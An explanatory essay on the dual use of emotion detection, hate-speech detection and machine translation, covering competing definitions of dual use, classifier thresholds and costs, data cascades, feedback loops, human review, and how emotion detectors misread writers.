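# The dual use of language technologies: emotion detection, hate-speech detection and machine translation

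## What the three tools do and what "dual use" means

Emotion detection, hate-speech detection and machine translation are tasks in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. An emotion detector labels a text with the feeling it expresses, such as *sadness* for "I can't see the point of any of it any more". A hate-speech detector labels a comment such as "People like you should be driven out of this town" as *hateful*. A machine translator converts text from one language to another, so that "Me duele el pecho desde anoche" becomes "My chest has hurt since last night".

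*NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that uses language technology to protect people: detecting depression in clinical records or social media posts, tracking a person's mood over time, and finding evidence of human-rights violations in Arabic, Russian, Ukrainian and English posts. The same technology can be used for other purposes. A lender can search for signs of despair as easily as a crisis line can. A filter that finds slurs can also find political slogans, and a translation system that lets a patient talk to a doctor also lets a police officer read an exile's posts. Researchers call this dual use, but they disagree about what the term covers, and this affects which harms they look for.

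### From labelled examples to a flag

Emotion and hate-speech detectors are usually classifiers, programs that assign a text to a category. To build one, developers collect texts and ask people to label, or annotate, them. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of a traditional safety classifier curate thousands of examples under a written policy but don't train the classifier on the policy. It learns whatever distinguishes the texts that annotators marked as unsafe from those they didn't. If most of the marked comments happen to contain a certain word, the classifier can learn to treat that word as evidence that a text is unsafe, even if the policy doesn't treat it that way.

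A trained classifier typically outputs a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API, a free service from Google's unit Jigsaw, returns such a number for "toxicity". Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This covers more than hate speech, since a rude remark about someone's cooking can be toxic without attacking any group. The service has separate scores for threats, insults and attacks on identity. A high score also does not mean that the harm is serious. Google tells developers who use its own safety classifier that the result indicates the probability that content is unsafe, not its severity, so a mild jibe that almost anyone would call rude may well score higher than a veiled threat.

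To turn a score into an action, an operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier might flag 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 10 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, is 47 per cent (80 of 170). At a threshold of 0.8, it might flag 50 hateful comments and 9 harmless ones. Precision rises to 85 per cent, but the classifier now misses half the hateful comments. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, and reducing one eventually increases the other.

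How many wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens after a comment is flagged. Perspective API's scores are offered for use in giving people feedback as they comment, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter what they see. A wrong flag briefly irritates a commenter if it only prompts them to recheck their wording, but it deprives them of readers if it hides the comment.

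A machine translator has no list of categories to choose from. It builds its output piece by piece, at each step computing how probable every possible next word is, given the source sentence and the words it has already produced. (Real systems work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) For a source sentence *x* and a translation *y₁ … yₙ*, the probability of the whole translation is

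P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

and the program looks for a sentence that makes this product large. Its mistakes therefore look different from a classifier's. A classifier can only be wrong by choosing another category from a short list. A translator can produce any sentence at all, including a fluent one that drops a negation or supplies a detail the source never contained, and a reader who does not know the source language has no easy way to notice.

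### One model for all three tasks

Until recently, an organisation that wanted these three abilities needed three systems. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do all three because it generates text in response to instructions, such as "name the emotion in this message", "does this comment break the following rule?" or "translate this into English".

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies text according to a written policy. It takes the policy and a text as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model, and the licence allows anyone to download, modify and deploy the model. OpenAI's example is a policy for finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum. A policy for finding posts about an upcoming demonstration would have the same form.

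Specialised classifiers keep some advantages. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the new model, which is also slow and expensive to run over everything on a platform. The company uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the larger model to assess. But Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API, and gives as one reason that there is now "less demand for a standalone tool". In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research.

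People who want to misuse language technology have noticed the same convenience. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), a case study from February, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that the company had banned. The users had asked the model to read, translate and analyse screenshots of English-language documents, some of them announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. They had also used it to debug code for a social-media monitoring tool. In their sales pitch, they promised that the tool would find online calls to attend human-rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The tool was to use Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model that Meta lets anyone download, for its analysis. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), from October, describes a user who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan platforms such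 as Facebook, TikTok and X for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content.

OpenAI did not see either tool run on its own models and could not confirm that anyone had deployed them, so this is evidence of planning. It also comes from a company describing abuse of its own product. The people in the February case had a chat account and a free download, and did not need a purpose-built translator or a trained protest classifier.

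### Three definitions of dual use

The traditional sense of "dual use" comes from export control. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Exporters need authorisation to send many of them abroad. The regulation also covers cyber-surveillance items likely to be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, but this makes it only slightly more relevant to language tools. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an item counts as a cyber-surveillance item only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance. Emotion recognition that can analyse stored video may qualify, but products for marketing or measuring user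 satisfaction generally do not.

That test excludes an ordinary translator and an emotion detector built to study customer complaints, even if a security service could use either one against dissidents. It might include a complete monitoring system built around such a component. The rule makes sense for customs officials, who need to know what is being shipped, but it is less helpful for software whose purpose depends on the text a user enters. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) makes the related argument that NLP tools are now so widely available that civilians can abuse them in ways unrelated to warfare, and that dividing uses into civilian and military overlooks these people.

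NLP researchers took up the term from *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016). The paper first describes ways a system can fail people, such as performing badly for groups missing from its training data or drawing false conclusions about individuals. Hovy and Spruit then turn to dual use. They write that even if researchers fix these problems and intend no harm, their work can have "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". For example, text classifiers that decode slang and hidden messages can help censors, while other NLP methods help expose censorship. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can establish who wrote a historical text, but it can also identify an anonymous political dissenter. Techniques for detecting fake reviews can also be used to generate them.

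Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, use a narrower definition. Drawing on a survey of NLP professionals, they limit dual use to "malicious reuse", in which someone takes code, data or a model that another person made without meaning harm and deliberately uses it against people. The definition explicitly excludes unintended secondary harms. It also excludes tools whose primary use is harmful, which in the paper's view include programs that predict whether an offender will reoffend.

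Kaffee and colleagues object that Hovy and Spruit's wording puts malicious reuse out of scope, but this seems to be a misreading. In Hovy and Spruit's examples, the researcher does not intend the consequences, but whoever writes the fake reviews or hunts for the dissenter does. Hovy and Spruit also explicitly warn about other people appropriating the technology for their own purposes.

Kaffee and colleagues give gender bias in translation as an example of what the narrow definition excludes, though it can still cause harm. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". A translator into English usually has to pick one, and if its training text pairs doctors with "he" more often than with "she", the more probable rendering of *O bir doktor* is "He is a doctor", even where the doctor is a woman. A reference letter translated this way would describe her to a foreign hospital as a man,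 although nobody repurposed the tool or meant harm. Kaffee and colleagues attribute such harm to the social context reflected in data and models, and treat it as a different problem from deliberate abuse. Strictly, Hovy and Spruit would also treat it separately, under bias, which they discuss earlier in their paper, but their phrase about unintended consequences is broad enough to include it.

The definition of harm has a second, less obvious gap. Kaffee and colleagues focus on violence, which they distinguish from "sanction", meaning violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking its rules. Taken literally, this could exempt a state that uses a translator to find and punish people under its own censorship law. They can hardly have intended that, since their proposed checklist for researchers includes a question about surveillance by governmental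 institutions, but the definition does not rule it out.

The broader definition also has a drawback, because it can cover almost anything. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of text-generation researchers that used this definition. One of the 23 respondents called the question about negative effects "ridiculous", since one could ask it of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Others listed the unlicensed use of copyrighted training text, or the poor treatment of the crowdworkers who help to train models. Van Miltenburg did not count the second of these as dual use, because researchers control those working conditions and the label would understate their responsibility. The hammer objection has some force against a term that covers everything, but less against asking about negative effects, because language technology, unlike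 a hammer, can process a million messages overnight.

### Malicious reuse, error and accurate use

For these three tools, the broad sense of "dual use" is more workable. In this sense, a tool, dataset or method is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Because this definition could cover almost anything, it helps to separate the ways the harm comes about.

*Malicious reuse* means deliberately harming people with a tool that was built without harmful intent. For example, a charity might publish a detector that finds despairing messages so that volunteers can answer them first. A lender could then download it, run it on a debt-advice forum and offer the most desperate members loans at ruinous rates.

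*Harm from error* happens because the output is wrong. For example, a clinic's translation tool drops the "not" from "do not take these tablets together", and the patient takes them together.

*Harm from accurate use* results from what somebody does with a correct output. For example, an employer buys an emotion detector to read staff messages, which is what the vendor sells it for. It correctly detects that a clerk has been miserable for weeks, so her manager quietly passes her over for promotion.

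Malicious reuse can overlap with error or accuracy, because it concerns the user's intent and they concern the tool's output. The lender, for example, profits because the charity's detector works. Malice and error combine when a police force hunts critics with a bad translator and arrests someone over a mistranslated joke.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. Suppose a government scans a million posts for the thousand that call for a demonstration. Its first classifier finds 600 of them and wrongly flags 20,000 others, so only about 3 flags in 100 are correct and officers waste most of their time. An improved classifier finds 950 and wrongly flags 500. This is excellent by the field's usual standards, and it reduces the harm from error, since 97.5 per cent fewer bystanders come under suspicion. But it also makes repression more effective. It exposes 350 more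 people who called for a protest, and because about two flags in three are now correct, acting on them is worth the officers' time.

Leaving such tools inaccurate would not solve the problem either, because people who protect others rely on the same accuracy. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that in human-rights and conflict monitoring, a misclassification may expose activists or mislead a humanitarian response. Withholding a model makes malicious reuse harder, but Kaffee and colleagues concede that it also keeps out people with legitimate purposes. Some of van Miltenburg's respondents instead wanted as much openness as possible, so that outsiders could find the faults.

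A remedy for misuse can also produce new errors. Van Miltenburg gives the example of software that detects machine-written essays, which might catch students who hand in generated work but will also accuse some who wrote their essays themselves.

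## How a design choice becomes a social effect

Before a hate-speech filter hides a comment, its developers and operators decide what to look for, which texts to use as training data, whom to ask for labels, how to train and test the classifier, where to set the threshold and what to do with flagged comments. Each decision limits the ones that follow. In a cascade, an early choice or mistake changes the later steps and, through them, what happens to people.

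In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) use the term "data cascades" for chains of problems that begin with poor data. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and Africa who worked on problems such as cancer detection and suicide prevention, and 92 per cent reported at least one cascade. In one example, developers had trained eye-disease detection models on clean images so that the models would perform well, but small specks of dust on an image made them fail in actual use. These are the practitioners' own accounts of what went wrong, and nobody reran the projects with better data to check them.

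### Task, texts and labels

Suppose the developers of a discussion forum want to protect its members from hate speech. If they define the task with only two labels, *hateful* and *not hateful*, then a slur quoted in a news report, a slur used jokingly among friends and a personal insult must each receive one of those two labels. A more accurate classifier will not recover the differences between these cases, because the labels do not record them.

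*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) lists questions for researchers to answer at this stage. For which speakers are they building the system? How does the task divide the world into categories? Which behaviour of the system would be harmful, to whom, and why? The forum's operators might care most about the member who reads a slur, or about the member whose harmless joke is removed, and their answer determines which mistakes they should count when testing the classifier. Blodgett and colleagues also want developers to consider whether to build the system at all, a question that is much easier to ask now than after launch.

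*Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) traces bias to research design, data, annotation, input representations and models. It defines bias as a mismatch between the labels and users a system should reflect and those it does reflect. Its main example of bias from research design is the field's preference for English. Researchers choose languages that already have data and tools, and their work then produces more of both. A forum whose members write in a neglected language may have to translate their posts before classifying them, which adds translation errors to the classifier's own.

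The choice of texts limits what the classifier can learn. Hovy and Prabhumoye point out that many grammar-analysis tools were trained on newspaper articles from the 1980s and 1990s, whose writers were typically white, middle-aged, educated men. These tools make more mistakes on text by people under 35 and by ethnic minorities, even in identifying nouns and verbs. A sentence's meaning can also depend on the speaker's age. For example, "That was a sick performance!" is praise from a teenager but probably not from an octogenarian.

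Examples of hate speech are also hard to collect because it is rare. If 1 per cent of posts are hateful, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 examples. Developers may search for slurs to find more, but the training data will then contain few of the ordinary posts in which the same words are harmless.

People then label the texts. Careless annotators are fairly easy to detect, according to Hovy and Prabhumoye. Careful annotators who consistently disagree are a harder problem, because neither side is necessarily wrong. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets differently from crowdworkers. Instructions also affect the labels, since annotators who know that a tweet is probably in African American English are less likely to call it offensive.

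The layout of the screen can change the labels annotators choose. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a labelling task, all with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. One version offered *hate speech*, *offensive language* and *neither* on a single screen, and 26.8 per cent of its annotations were *hate speech*. In another, annotators went through all their tweets looking for hate speech, then again for offensive language. The share labelled *hate speech* was 33.5 per cent, a quarter more than in the single-screen version.

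Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each version. The classifiers' hate-speech predictions for the same unseen tweets had agreement scores of 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Different people annotated each version, so some of the disagreement may come from the annotators rather than the screens. But random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that a choice most developers would consider trivial affects the classifier.

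### The model and the test

Hovy and Prabhumoye list two further sources of bias that enter during training. First, a classifier usually starts from numerical representations of words that developers derived from huge collections of text, and these contain associations such as "woman" with "homemaker". Second, the model may exaggerate patterns in its training examples. If every hateful example happens to come from a woman, the model can learn to treat signs of female authorship as evidence of hatefulness. Machine translation can also exaggerate patterns, as in a 2020 study Hovy and Prabhumoye cite, where it made authors sound older and more male than in the original.

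Developers could catch many of these problems in testing, but a single overall figure can hide them. To see why, take the false positive rate (FPR) among harmless posts and add two more quantities: the true positive rate (TPR), or share of hateful posts that the classifier catches, and the base rate *b*, the share of all posts that are hateful. Correct flags then make up TPR × *b* of all posts, and false flags FPR × (1 − *b*), so that

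precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

In a hypothetical forum, two groups of members each write 100,000 posts, 1 per cent of them hateful. A hate-speech classifier catches 90 per cent of the hateful posts in both groups. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of group A's harmless posts and 4 per cent of group B's, perhaps because the developers collected little text in group B's dialect.

| | Group A | Group B |
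|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| Precision | 31% | 19% |

Most flags are wrong even for group A, because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 99 to 1. Group B gets twice as many false flags, although its members are no more hateful. A program that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate, so the classifier's overall accuracy of 97 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds.

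A test set with too many hateful posts would also hide the problem. If half the test posts were hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of 98 per cent for group A and 96 per cent for group B. The forum might reasonably conclude that its flags were nearly always right, and let the software remove posts without review. Hovy and Prabhumoye recommend testing on several data sets and reporting results for each subgroup. The developers would also need to use the forum's real base rate of hateful posts.

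The rates per post understate the effect on regular users. If errors were independent, someone in group A who wrote ten harmless posts would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag, and someone in group B a 34 per cent chance. But errors that come from dialect are unlikely to be independent. They would tend to affect the same people repeatedly, so fewer members would be affected, but some of them would lose many posts.

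### Choosing a threshold

The threshold should depend on what a mistake costs. The calculation requires a calibrated score, meaning that among all texts with a score of *p*, a share *p* really have the property. Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a text with score *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

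(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which means p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, it is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes in restating the rule, which it credits to Elkan's 2001 work. Many programmers use 0.5 regardless of how the errors compare, because it is the default in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

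A university might scan a student forum for despair so that counsellors can offer help. If an unnecessary offer does 1 unit of harm and missing a student in despair does 4, the threshold for offering help is a score of 0.2. Of 100 students whose messages score 0.3, about 30 are in despair. Writing to all 100 would do about 70 units of harm through unnecessary offers, while writing to none would do about 120, so the counsellors should write to all of them.

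The university's administrators then obtain the list of flagged students and decide to put them on compulsory leave. Wrongly sending a student home does 4 units of harm, and failing to send home one who is in despair does 1. Sending the same 100 students home now does 280 units of harm, while doing nothing does 30. The detector is as accurate as before, but its threshold was chosen so that counsellors would miss few students, and most of those flagged at this score are not in despair. Punishing students on the basis of such a list is indefensible, even though using it to offer help is tolerable. If the administrators receive the names without the scores, they cannot apply a stricter threshold.

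A stricter threshold might not be enough either. The formula assigns no harm to correct decisions, but a despairing student who is correctly flagged and put on compulsory leave could end up worse off than if they had been overlooked. If a correct flag does more harm than a miss, no score is high enough to justify acting on it. Better calibration will not remove this harm, because it comes from accurate use.

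How heavily to weigh each kind of error is a moral judgement. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) warns against letting a model's scores determine this implicitly and recommends asking domain experts for a plausible range of values. That is better, but the experts here might well be the administrators, and students would probably consider wrongful leave more serious than administrators would. Blodgett and colleagues' questions about who takes part in such decisions therefore apply here too. The forum's operators should also check calibration separately for each group, because a score can be calibrated over all posts but too high for one dialect and too low for another.

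### From a flag to a person

The operator can also send uncertain cases to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) replaces the single threshold with two, assuming that each review adds a loss of C_man and that the reviewer is always right. Review then has the lowest expected loss for scores between C_man / C_FN and 1 − C_man / C_FP, as long as the lower limit is below the upper one. If C_man is 0.4, the counsellors should ignore scores below 0.1, write automatically above 0.6 and read the messages in between. For compulsory leave, the limits rise to 0.4 and 0.9.

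Real reviewers are not always right, and seeing the model's answer can influence them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators label themes in community conversations, such as people's reasons for accepting or refusing a vaccine. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't speed them up. In the main experiment, annotators averaged 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels.

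Schroeder and colleagues found that the language models scored significantly better against these reviewed labels than against labels from people working alone. An organisation that tested its classifier this way would partly be measuring how much the classifier's suggestions had influenced the reviewers. The tasks were subjective, and some suggestions may have improved the labels. But agreement between a reviewer and a model is weak evidence that the model is right if the reviewer saw its answer first.

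The problem extends beyond subjective tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined how people correct AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data. It reports that annotators with a more negative view of AI made more corrections, including some unnecessary ones, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey about their attitudes, so the comparison covers a self-selected minority.

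When a reviewer or the software acts on a false flag, the consequences can reach people whose own posts were never flagged. Blodgett and colleagues discuss toxicity detectors that give higher scores to tweets with features of African American English. Speakers of this variety may have more posts removed and less room to speak freely online. They may change how they write to avoid removal, and other people may come to see the variety itself as offensive.

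### When flags become labels

A platform collects new text every day and has an incentive to retrain its classifier on it. The easiest labels to obtain are the classifier's own flags. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, extends the concern about data quality to these "pseudolabels" and to judgements made by other models.

If the developers of the invented forum's classifier treated every flag as a correct label, they would mark 2,880 posts by group A and 4,860 by group B as hateful. The rate of hate speech in the new data would be 2.9 per cent for group A and 4.9 per cent for group B, although the true rate is 1 per cent in both. They would also label as harmless the 100 hateful posts that the classifier missed in each group. If they tested the old classifier against these labels, it would get a perfect score.

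Copying flags in this way preserves the original error but does not necessarily enlarge it. The error grows if the retrained model exaggerates the link between dialect and hatefulness, or if the flags influence where moderators look next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse a mathematical model of the second possibility for police patrols. Each day an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there. Any crime the officer discovers is added to that neighbourhood's record, which makes another visit there more likely.

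If the crime rate is 10 per cent in one neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the one with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the initial records, so the system cannot detect that the rates are the same. Reports from residents help because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. In the first example, the neighbourhood with less crime should receive 48 per cent of visits, in proportion to its crime. The paper's formula gives it 46 per cent if residents' reports have half the weight in the data, 38 per cent if they have a tenth, and 9 per cent if they have a hundredth.

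Moderators who search for hate speech mainly where they found it before could create a similar loop, in which users' complaints correspond to residents' reports. The comparison is limited because Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate, whereas users sometimes organise to report posts by people they dislike. Such complaints would add to the bias instead of correcting it.

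Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that retraining creates a loop when the system's decisions determine which examples enter the data. This loop disappears if the forum labels a random sample of all posts, flagged or not, but others may remain. For example, members of group B who tire of losing posts may leave, so even a random sample contains less of their writing. Pagan and colleagues add that feedback can also reduce bias, so a loop is not in itself a sign of harm.

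The loop can corrupt testing as well as training. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes two effects in recommender systems, where only recommended items receive feedback. Adding that feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, while adding it to the test data biases the evaluation. A forum that does both loses its best chance of noticing that its training data has become less representative.

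### How good is the evidence for cascades?

Showing that a design choice harmed people, for example that a badly chosen data set silenced a minority, takes more than a convincing story. Researchers would have to vary the choice, keep everything else the same and measure what happens to people. Kern and colleagues varied the screen and measured the effect on the classifiers' predictions, but not on people whose posts might be removed. Ensign and colleagues prove that their feedback loop occurs under stated assumptions, but how closely any real police force or platform meets those assumptions remains open.

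The last links have received much less attention. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in NLP. Thirty gave the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure it. Many of the papers justified studying a model's associations by mentioning effects on, for example, job applications, but did not measure those effects.

Bias in a general-purpose language model can also matter less than the data later used to adapt it. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tests whether such bias passes into classifiers that developers build from the model. In one task, which was to identify people's occupations from their biographies, the proportion of women in each occupation's training examples explained more of the final classifier's gender bias than the original model's associations did. This is a statistical comparison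 and may not hold for hate speech. Still, it suggests that a forum could gain more by fixing its own labels than by looking for a less biased model.

*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) analysed some 58,000 papers and found that geographical inequality in NLP research increases from data to models to deployed products. This is consistent with a cascade from each stage to the next, but there could also be a simpler explanation. Later stages cost more, so rich institutions would dominate them whatever the data looked like. The sample of deployment papers was also small (97).

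Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP through the Lens of the Jim Code*, object that all such analyses start too late. They trace bias in NLP to centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia, and argue that only addressing those problems will fix it. They may be right about where the prejudice comes from. But Kern and colleagues' annotators all came from the same society, and their labels still changed when they were shown a different screen, so developers can improve the annotation screen in the meantime.

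For an individual case, an investigator can ask whether the outcome would have been different without the early choice. The labels caused a post's removal only if a classifier retrained on labels from group B's members would not flag the post, and a moderator would not have removed it anyway after a complaint. Nobody can check this without the old model, the scores and the moderator's reasons, so if these are missing, the link remains plausible at best.

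### Where review and appeal can break the chain

A reviewer who checks a flag before anyone acts on it can stop a false flag from reaching a person, provided that the reviewer judges independently. The safest arrangement is for reviewers to choose a label before they see the model's. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, uses a weaker safeguard, in which reviewers see the model's suggestion but have to select a label themselves instead of clicking to approve or reject it. This may not be enough, since Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also selected their own labels and still followed the suggestions.

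Appeals come after the harm has begun, but they bring information that the reviewer may have lacked, such as what a phrase means among the people who use it. A successful appeal restores one post, and it helps other people only if the platform also corrects the label and uses it in the next round of training. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small content-labelling model, proposes doing this for future versions, using moderators' feedback and users' appeals.

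However, appeals are a skewed sample of errors. People who know the rules and have time to argue will appeal more often than others, and hardly anyone will appeal when the platform fails to remove their own hateful post. A platform that learned only from appeals would gradually become more lenient towards its most persistent users. Moderators would still need to check a random sample of posts from each group, including posts that were not flagged.

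Neither remedy helps much when the operator conceals the flag. A forum member can see that a post has disappeared and ask why, but an employee whose manager has quietly read her emotion scores, or a dissident on a police list, has not been told of any decision to appeal.

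## How emotion detection works and whom it misreads

Most emotion detectors learn how strangers would describe the emotion in a text. That description often matches what the writer feels, but the two differ when the writer is joking or being polite, or when the strangers don't share the writer's way of speaking. A manager who reads an employee's emotion scores will probably still take them as a record of how the employee feels.

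### Four questions about one sentence

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or, as sarcasm, annoyance. Suppose a student who dreads an early lecture posts this as a joke for friends, meaning to convey annoyance, and the lecturer sees it. The wording is positive, and the lecturer perceives joy. A detector that outputs *joy* would be right about the lecturer's impression but wrong about the student's feelings.

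Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes between inferring what a writer feels, what the writer tries to convey, what a reader perceives and how emotional the wording is. Mohammad says many systems measure only the wording, even when their stated goal is something else. That may be good enough for kettle reviews, where angry words usually mean that the reviewer dislikes the kettle, but it works less well for film reviews, where angry words may describe the plot.

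Mohammad also says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state. People cannot fully determine each other's emotions, or even their own, and access to every electrical signal in the brain would not capture the whole experience. But Mohammad thinks machines can sometimes infer a small part of what people feel or try to convey, well enough to be useful, and compares this to machine translation, which is often helpful even though the program does not understand the text.

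The "no" sets a very high bar that even a close friend could not meet. The practical question is what a partial, fallible guess is useful for. A helpline volunteer can use one to decide which message to open first. An insurer that raises someone's premium based on a guess about their mental health can do harm even if the guess is right.

### Categories and scales

Developers must also choose which emotions a detector can report. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: joy, sadness, surprise, disgust, anger and fear. Robert Plutchik added anticipation and trust. GoEmotions, a 2020 collection of labelled Reddit posts, uses 27 emotions and a neutral category.

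The choice of labels affects what the detector can get right. Ekman's list has no annoyance, so an annotator who spots the student's sarcasm has to label it anger, which sounds much more serious. GoEmotions includes annoyance, but its annotators also have to distinguish joy from excitement, and two sensible people may well disagree about which applies.

Other researchers use scales instead of categories. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to intense, and dominance from powerless to in control. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives contentment the coordinates 0.75, 0.22 and 0.564, and sadness −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672. Scales can record that one person is slightly sad and another desperate, which a yes-or-no category cannot. They are less convenient for searching for a particular emotion, because people talk about guilt and pride and hardly ever about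 dominance.

### Three ways to score the sentence

The simplest detectors look words up in a list. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes two widely used lists. The NRC Emotion Lexicon marks about 14,000 English terms as associated or not associated with each of Plutchik's eight emotions, and the NRC-VAD lexicon scores about 20,000 terms for valence, arousal and dominance. For the NRC-VAD scores, annotators saw four words at a time and picked the ones highest and lowest on one of these dimensions.

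*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) uses NRC-VAD to score social media posts. It first subtracts 0.5 from every word's score, so that zero is neutral, and then weights each word by how often it occurs:

valence of post = sum over words of (occurrences of word / total words in post) × valence of word

Suppose "love" scores 0.5, "morning" 0.2, "classes" 0.1 and "I" 0. "I love morning classes" then scores 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, which is mildly positive. If "don't" is not in the list, "I don't love morning classes" scores 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. The negation lowers the score only slightly, and only because it adds a word to the sentence. A word list cannot detect sarcasm.

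Fine-tuned models take word order into account. Developers start with a language model such as BERT, which has learned patterns from a large amount of text, and train it further on a smaller set of texts with emotion labels. Such a model can learn that "don't" reverses "love". Whether it labels the student's sentence as joy or annoyance depends on how annotators labelled similar sentences.

With a large language model, the operator needs no emotion labels and can add context to the question, such as the student's earlier complaints about getting up. The context makes the sarcasm easier to recognise, but Mohammad points out that using it creates a privacy problem, because the system's guesses improve with more information about the person.

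### Whose reading becomes the label

Li and colleagues tested how well other people's emotion labels match a writer's own. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit a total of 729 of their own posts and label the emotions in each, using the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three were in-group annotators, who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the posts too.

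The study reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both precision (the share of named emotions that the writer had chosen) and recall (the share of the writer's chosen emotions that were found) are high. In-group annotators scored 0.32, other annotators 0.28 and the language models 0.40. The models scored higher because their recall was 50 per cent, against 29 per cent for in-group annotators. Their precision was no better, at 38 per cent, so most of the emotions they named were ones the writer had not chosen.

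These scores are low partly because the test was strict. A reader who chose *excitement* where the writer chose *joy* got no credit. More than half the posts also contained images, so this was not purely a test of reading. The writers marked the emotions they believed a post expressed, which is closer to what they wanted to convey than to what they felt. Some misses are easy to understand. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and labelled the post with *love*, *excitement* and *optimism*, none of which the words mention.

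Outside annotators can miss negative feelings too. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own emotion labels with annotators' labels and found cases where customers reported annoyance but annotators labeled the message neutral.

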